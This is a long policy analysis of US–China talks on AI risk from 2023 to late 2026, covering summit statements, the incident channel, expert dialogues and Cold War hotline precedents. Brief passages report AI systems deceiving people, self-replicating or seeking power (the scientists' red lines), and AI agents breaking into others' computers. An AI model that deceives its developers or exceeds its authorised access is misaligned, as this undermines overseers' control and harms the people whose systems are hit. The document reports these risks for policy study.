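Center blames Beijing. He said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese officials were courteous but did not take the risks seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. Similarly, four people who attended said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side had dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security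 adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

A common explanation is that the wrong people met. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch.

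The lists of agencies make this less clear. China's delegation included its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. The United States listed only the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Perhaps the Chinese agencies did not send specialists, or perhaps Yang did most of the talking. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which is odd because neither list includes a defence ministry.

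The two sides' aims probably mattered more than their expertise. Washington had tightened its chip controls four weeks before Woodside, so it was asking China to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while trying to slow China's progress in building it. The Biden administration would not relax the controls in return for safety commitments, and Singer thinks it was right to refuse. The refusal left Beijing with little to gain from the agenda the Americans wanted.

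Even so, Beijing did not formally end the talks. Sullivan visited China in August 2024, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reported an agreement to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentioned only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. No second round took place under Biden.

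Beijing was treating nuclear talks much the same way. By June it had declined to schedule a follow-up to a November 2023 arms control meeting and had given no substantive answer to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). In July it suspended the arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The American election was also approaching, and Chinese officials had little reason to make concessions to a government that might soon leave office. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned in May that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

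### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the election. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official English translation of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) has the same words. Both texts then call for prudence in developing military AI, though the American version has "prudent and responsible manner" where the Chinese has "prudent and responsible attitude".

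After the differences over Woodside and Geneva, such a close match means diplomats almost certainly negotiated the sentence in advance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to reports that the Americans had been pushing a reluctant China to agree, and suggests this may be why Beijing's main readout put the nuclear line at the very end of the body.

The Lima statement is only a political declaration. The presidents signed no joint document, and they affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising something. Neither text suggests that the two governments meant to create law.

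It is also narrow. Several uses of AI could affect a nuclear war without taking the final decision away from a person.

| Use of AI | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear launch without a human decision | Yes |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | No |
| Choosing targets or recommending a response | No |
| Attacking the other side's nuclear command by computer | No |
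| Controlling conventional weapons, including those that can hit nuclear forces | Only through the general call for prudence |

The omission of early warning may be the most dangerous. If an AI system analysing satellite and radar data reported that missiles were on their way, a president might have ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would base it on an AI assessment that nobody had time to check.

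On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system that did not use AI mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The Lima statement would not stop either government from replacing an officer in Petrov's position with software.

US policy goes further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which would include a job like Petrov's. China has published no equivalent promise. The Pentagon says China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make the reliability of its warning systems much more important.

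The two presidents could agree on the sentence because it required them to give up almost nothing. Sullivan told reporters that neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and called human control a "straightforward proposition", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Paul Scharre of CNAS had already called it "a low bar to clear" in May, as quoted in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024).

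The two governments also didn't have to trust each other. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and would have done so whatever the other decided. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce this. This avoided the need for verification, which would have been hopeless because no government would let a rival inspect its nuclear command software.

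It was still the first time China had made such a statement, according to WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained the same principle. It presumably objected to something else in the blueprint or preferred to make the statement directly to an American president.

The Geneva talks may have contributed to the Lima statement, which both governments presented as building on their AI dialogue and on the UN resolutions they had co-sponsored. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its readout of the Geneva talks, but The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

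### A new administration and the Busan meeting

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but told the Los Angeles Times that they did not seem particularly interested. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety that ended when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

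In July 2025 the two governments published rival plans. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, under the heading "Winning the Race". Under the plan, CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks, but the section on diplomacy was about selling American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July, alongside its proposal for WAICO.

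Both plans supported testing and open models. The American plan favoured these models for their "geostrategic value", as MacCarthy and Schonander note, and most leading Chinese models were already open. Neither government proposed to reopen the Geneva talks.

Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025 at an air base in Busan, South Korea, their first in-person meeting since 2019. Neither government's published outcomes included a commitment on AI safety. According to the list the White House published two days after the meeting, China would suspend new controls on rare earths, buy American soybeans and restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States would lower some tariffs and suspend for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

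According to Beijing's account of the conversation, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and wanted the responsible departments to talk more. This was a non-binding invitation to talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

From Woodside to Busan, the two governments did not agree on testing, licences, caps or halts, or even on a duty to notify each other of a serious incident, which is the lightest measure a decision on AI could contain. The Lima statement concerns how the two governments control their own nuclear weapons, so even as a treaty it would have required nothing of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

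### What private experts agreed

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1 and talks between private experts Track 2. Governments are informed of Track 2 talks but not committed by them. Track 2 participants from the United States and China went much further than their governments.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Early participants included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group published four statements between 2023 and 2025.

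- At Ditchley Park in England, in October 2023, they called for governments to register models above a certain level of capability, track incidents and require independent audits. A system that crossed agreed red lines should be shut down immediately, along with all its copies.
- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed five such lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers.
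- In Venice, in September 2024, they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on safety and verification.
- In Shanghai, in July 2025, they warned that some systems already showed signs of deceiving people. They wanted developers to demonstrate that a model was safe before deploying it.

The Ditchley statement alone touches on four of the five measures that a decision on AI could contain, if registration counts as a weak form of licensing. It omits only a cap on compute. But the scientists had no authority to commit anyone, and they did not have to decide who would order a shutdown or what would happen if a government refused.

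The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue since 2019, mostly about military AI. Much of its work is on vocabulary. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that by February 2023 one side had proposed 64 terms and the other 42, and that they had jointly interpreted 25 of them. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". The work is slow, but negotiators who want to restrict autonomous weapons need to know what the other side means by autonomy.

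Former officials lead another channel, the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue. Participants in its August 2024 meeting included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024).

### Did the experts influence their governments?

The boldest claim, quoted in DefenseScoop (2024), is that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the Woodside summit's results without Track 2 dialogues, because the subject was so complicated that someone had to prepare officials for it. This is plausible, but AI might well have reached the agenda anyway, since ChatGPT had been public for a year and both governments had attended the Bletchley summit two weeks earlier.

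Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) claims more modestly that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has explored new issues before governments had fully developed their positions. Brookings is assessing a dialogue it helped organise, and its claim leaves open whether officials later used any of the ideas. The terms the two sides discussed in Munich do not appear in the Lima statement.

Governments can also influence what the experts say. CPIFA has close ties to China's Foreign Ministry, and a retired ambassador at such a meeting may be explaining a position that Beijing has already adopted. When officials later state the same position, it can look as if the experts persuaded them.

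The scientists' red lines have a closer counterpart in Chinese policy, the AI Safety Governance Framework that a standards committee published in September 2024. It warns that AI might copy itself, seek outside power and try to take control from humans. The first two dangers were also among the red lines that Yao and his colleagues had proposed in Beijing six months earlier. But both groups could have taken them from the research literature, where they had been common for years. And in Geneva, at the only official talks of the period, Chinese officials were reportedly still calling runaway AI an academic concern two months after the Beijing statement, so if the scientists did persuade anyone in the Chinese government, they had not yet persuaded this delegation.

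## What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have made two written agreements on AI, both in September. One sets up a dialogue on risks and benefits, and the other sets up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Since then, Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have spoken of joint rules and of keeping humans in charge of military decisions, but only in interviews and press conferences.

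### Beijing, May

The two governments returned to the subject partly because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which put cyber risk on the agenda for Trump's visit. Cyber risk was easier for them to discuss than runaway AI because a model that can break into a bank's computers threatens Chinese banks as well as American ones. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had reportedly called runaway AI academic.

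After the visit, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would talk about AI, but they did not formalise the arrangement. Their statements in September suggest they had settled little in May. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue, implying that it was new. China's Commerce Ministry also called a meeting that month the "first dialogue" on AI, though it meant the first within the two countries' trade negotiations.

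### New York, 20 September

That meeting took place in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent focused on this proposal during the talks, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

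The first Chinese account, a brief Xinhua report, said the two teams had held dialogues on AI-related issues and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman listed what the negotiators had discussed, including tariffs, a trade council and an investment council, then mentioned the AI dialogue in a single sentence, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) shows.

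The officials who led the Geneva talks in 2024 had no power to bargain over tariffs. Bessent and He are far more senior and can trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. But AI is only one of the many issues they handle, so a dispute over tariffs could now delay the AI talks.

A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the schedule had been very tight, so the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian). Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

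### Washington, 24–26 September

Neither government had seemed likely to agree to a deal on AI risk that month. Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. Chinese leaders and state media accused Dario Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States win it.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both of these reactions and quotes the two official texts that followed the summit. When the presidents met on Thursday 24 September, Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and guard together against misuse of the technology. The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday, and the Chinese State Council published its version on Saturday.

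| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that the negotiators must have worked from common wording. The most visible difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's new term for artificial intelligence in general. This is broader than what researchers call "superintelligence", so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary model.

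The White House said both leaders agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but China has not confirmed the agreement. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further. The State Council continued to write "AI".

The American wording, "by" November, gave Washington slightly more room than the Chinese "in" November, because a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted New York as the first. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* nevertheless described the November talks as inaugural.

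A bigger problem is that the White House did not define an incident, as Stan pointed out. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kinds of notice each government would give. The two governments agreed to establish a channel but did not commit to using it. Neither text settles whether Washington would have to tell Beijing, how soon, or in how much detail, if an American company's agents broke into other people's computers again, as OpenAI's did in July.

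As published, both commitments are soft law, because the participants do not appear to have intended them to be binding. An agreement to "exchange views" gives neither country a right that the other could violate. The promise of a channel comes closer to an obligation, but it sets no deadline and does not define its main term.

They still go further than anything the two governments agreed to between 2023 and 2025, when neither had accepted even the principle of notifying the other of incidents.

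The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

### Two ideas of what the dialogue is for

Within days, US and Chinese officials gave accounts of the dialogue that are hard to reconcile. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. On 28 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the same dialogue an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone. He added that the UN should have the central role in governing AI.

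Kratsios and Guo could probably both support a meeting held only to exchange information. They would disagree if someone proposed a rule, because China would want to take it to the UN and the United States would not.

Bessent's list of possible topics avoided this problem. According to Yeni Safak, he suggested that the two governments might discuss how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both countries have an interest in preventing these things, whatever they think of the UN.

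Yuyuan Tantian's account of the November agenda was more demanding and had three parts. The governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and when a model is seriously out of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Lastly, they should place AI in a broader framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

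The second part would go well beyond the September texts, because a consequence for failing to report would make reporting through the channel something like an obligation. No American official is known to have accepted this. The third part looks much like what Kratsios ruled out. But Yuyuan Tantian is a semi-official commentator, so Chinese negotiators could drop any of these points without contradicting a government statement.

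The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought cooperation at the federal level might be slow and suggested that his state could go first. California would have to use something like parallel laws or informal exchanges, since the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

### Preparing for November

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the US–China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*.

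Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

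Testing models before release demands more than notifying the other side of an incident, so it would be a new subject for the two governments. But an exchange of best practices would not require anyone to test models. CAISI and a Chinese institute could compare methods for a year while every developer in both countries kept releasing models on its own schedule.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese publisher Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued that the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Unlike Bessent's proposal, this one would impose duties on developers. Each country could carry out such an agreement through its own law, without having to let in the other's inspectors.

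Details of the channel were still vague on 17 November, two days before the presidents met again. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

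### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua. According to the Chinese readout, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for stable relations, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

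The only written record of the meeting is Chinese. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not published a readout by 20 November. In the Chinese account, Xi calls for human control, but his sentence does not say that Trump agreed. Nothing Trump said afterwards contradicts it.

In his remarks to the other APEC leaders that day, Trump had vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives a longer account, in which Trump called super intelligence "almost completely good", conceded that it had "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it".

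After the summit, Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they were going to "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). At the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that no details have followed on what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

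These remarks can be at least partly reconciled. Trump seems to use "globalist" regulation to mean rules made by international bodies, where dozens of governments would have a say over American companies. A deal between two presidents does not have that drawback for him, and Kratsios had made much the same distinction in September.

Even so, Trump's position had changed. In September he accepted the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. That objection applies to a rule made with China at least as much as to one made at the UN. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

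Trump's condition about trillions of dollars also limits which guardrails are possible. A duty to report incidents would cost companies little, and so would most testing. A cap on compute or an order to halt a project could wipe out a large part of an AI company's value, and investors would probably react before the rule took effect. If Trump means what he said, joint rules would have to be ones that cost companies relatively little.

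### What Bessent said about military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that military AI decisions should involve humans, and called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese readout, Xi calls for human control of AI in general, without specifically mentioning military AI.

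Bessent described the understanding in at least three ways during the interview, and they do not mean the same thing.

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a general orders an attack on an airfield and a group of drones then selects which aircraft to destroy, the attack satisfies the third version, because the general launched the operation. It violates the first, because the drones made military decisions without a person. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action of its own.

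The third version would be easy to accept because armed forces hardly ever start a major operation without a human order. The first would restrict many of the autonomous weapons that both countries are developing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human participation would be enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

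The Shenzhen understanding would go further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but its standing is much weaker. Both governments published the Lima statement, while the only source for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview with one American official, who isn't responsible for the armed forces.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the idea. He told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended unless governments specified which decisions humans must make. He said China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He also thought experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and should work them out before paying "a terrible price".

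On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility and judgement in the military, according to Frudd, but Congress has not passed them. If passed, the bills would bind the Pentagon more firmly than anything Bessent described.

Treasury Secretary Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said the United States had to stay ahead in AI. He also called Chinese models dangerous and said frontier American laboratories were the country's best defence against them. He does not expect Trump's guardrails, whatever they are, to slow American developers.

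### Did the November round take place?

There is no known record that the dialogue met in November. If it did, who attended and what they discussed are not publicly known.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, that officials were preparing it through the trade negotiations, and that Bessent and He had chaired the first round in September. No other source for the date has emerged. The article is also slightly off in saying that the two governments agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter, since both official texts specified November.

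The date is a little surprising, because 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving, when many American officials are on holiday. It also came at a bad moment in the trade talks. Two days earlier, Washington had announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. China's Commerce Ministry said it might respond.

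When Abiri's article appeared on 24 November, Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The silence since then may mean that the meeting was delayed, or that officials met and agreed to announce nothing. The White House might also count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue.

The second round of AI talks seems more likely to have been delayed than held without an announcement. That same week, a farm trade working group met in Beijing on Monday and Tuesday, and the Commerce Ministry announced the meeting on Wednesday, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The ministry had also confirmed the AI talks in New York within days, and it would have had little reason to hide a second round that both presidents had publicly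 promised.

There is also no known announcement that the channel is operating. The two governments may already have each other's phone numbers, but they have not told the public or the companies that would have to supply the information.

### Miami, December

Xi plans to attend the December summit of the G20, the group of large economies, which the United States is hosting in Miami. He and Trump would then meet for the fourth time this year. The G20 is unlikely to produce rules on AI, because the Trump administration has asked G20 members not to govern the technology, as Stan reported. Any progress would have to come from the presidents' meeting.

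Trump and Xi will also need to spend time on trade, because their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's team needed to negotiate "night and day" before the Miami meeting to prevent further American export controls. The meeting could still produce a short statement on AI, perhaps with a new date for the dialogue. A better sign of progress would be a definition of an incident, or the names of the offices that will send and receive warnings.

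### How analysts read the record

Some analysts see a reasonable start. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks the channel could remain useful during tension, provided the two governments can protect sensitive information. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the presidents had already reached consensus on a range of issues and that officials on both sides now needed to put it into practice. Yuyuan Tantian's contacts, who included a former OpenAI engineer and participants in unofficial talks, were more optimistic than a few months earlier.

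Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He told a panel that the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

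Another reason for doubt is that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this had reduced Trump's ability to deliver what he promised Xi. The loss matters more for joint rules on companies, which would probably need a statute, than for an incident channel, which a president can set up without Congress.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that he expected the two governments to start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. He said AI and chip controls would take longer (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Board of Trade's timeline supports his view. The two governments created the board after the May summit, but it first met only on 13 November, by video. By that standard, two months without visible progress on the AI channel is slow but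 not yet a failure.

McGuire's reading currently fits the record better, because there have been no new written commitments since September. But the presidents have kept talking about AI, and Trump now says he wants joint rules, which he was resisting two months earlier. A written definition of an incident would be stronger evidence against McGuire's reading than more friendly remarks. The table shows where each item stood in early December 2026.

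| Item | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between the governments on AI (May) | Beijing's confirmation after the visit | Not formalised until September |
| Alerts about incidents that threaten national security (New York) | American proposal, reported by Stan | Led to the incident channel |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (Washington) | Written by both governments | Soft law, and no record of a round in November |
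| Incident channel (Washington) | Written by both governments | Soft law, with no public definition of an incident and no sign of operation |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (Washington) | White House only | Beijing "respects" the wording but writes "AI" |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech of 10 November | An expectation |
| AI under human control (Shenzhen) | Xi, in the Chinese readout | A call, with no joint text |
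| More cooperation on AI (Shenzhen) | Chinese readout | No details |
| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump, spoken | No details |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent, spoken | In no written statement after the talks |

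## Would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

The two governments have published almost nothing about how the incident channel they announced in September 2026 will operate. Earlier hotlines and warning agreements give a fairly good idea of what it needs. The US–Soviet ones mostly worked, but the US–China ones have tended to fail when relations were bad.

### What the two governments still have to settle

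| Element | What it settles | Published by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as AI incidents | No |
| Threshold | How bad an incident must be | No, beyond the word "serious" |
| Contact points | Which offices answer, day and night | No |
| Deadline | How soon a warning must go out | No, beyond talk of prompt warnings |
| Message format | What a warning contains, and in which language | No |
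| Protection for secrets | What a warning may leave out, and who may read it | No |
| Tests | How often the two offices practise | No |

The word "serious" comes from Scott Bessent's speech of 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials may have settled more in private, but AI companies would have to supply most of the information, and they cannot prepare for a definition and a deadline they have never seen.

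The most developed design comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It defines an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A slow decline in a model's performance would not count. *Incident reporting*, a short policy brief, sets numerical thresholds instead. A government would report within 48 hours if an AI system had killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

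Both thresholds have problems. A faulty ordering system at a supermarket chain could lose $200,000 and be of no interest to the Chinese government. An AI agent that broke into a power company and did nothing there might not need a large-scale response, but the other government would very much want to know about it.

The two governments would also have to decide whether the channel covers stolen models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of domestic reporting in the United States, excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. A channel between governments could hardly exclude such incidents, because a criminal who stole a model's weights could use them against either country.

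Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and CAISI as the US contact points, and the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration as the Chinese ones. Each pair would combine diplomats with people who understand the models. Elmgren and Koh also want regular exchanges between emergencies, so that the staff know each other and the equipment works. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes continuous sharing from the formal report of a particular incident.

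A contact point is useful only if it passes warnings on to the people who need them. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case he could use to authorise a nuclear strike.

### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time to be accurate. Each government wrote in its own language. Each also prepared one-time encryption keys for its own messages, so neither had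 to show the other its secret code machines. Operators tested the line every hour.

The line proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet ships nearby could watch the aircraft and confirm this.

The 1963 memorandum created a line but did not oblige either side to use it. The Accidents Agreement of September 1971 added that obligation. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, if they could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its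 own territory towards the other country.

In October 1986, after an explosion in a missile tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda, the Soviet Union told the United States within about a day that there was no danger of a nuclear detonation. That April, it had said nothing about the accident at the Chernobyl power station, which the 1971 agreement did not cover, for more than two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

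The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed each other. It banned mock attacks, required agreed signals, and set up annual meetings where naval officers reviewed the year's complaints in private. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the mid-1980s the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

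In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centers handle routine notices and leave crises to the leaders' hotline. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side uses them to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch area and the expected area of impact. This threshold is clear because nobody has to judge whether a launch is serious.

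The launch notices have outlasted nearly all other nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia. When Russia suspended the last arms control treaty between them in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. In November 2024 it used the centres to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new missile at Ukraine, although it said the agreement did not require this for a weapon of that range.

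### Why the Chinese lines went unanswered

The presidents of the United States and China have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the presidential line after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice of a call, which makes it nearly useless if an AI system is spreading through computer networks.

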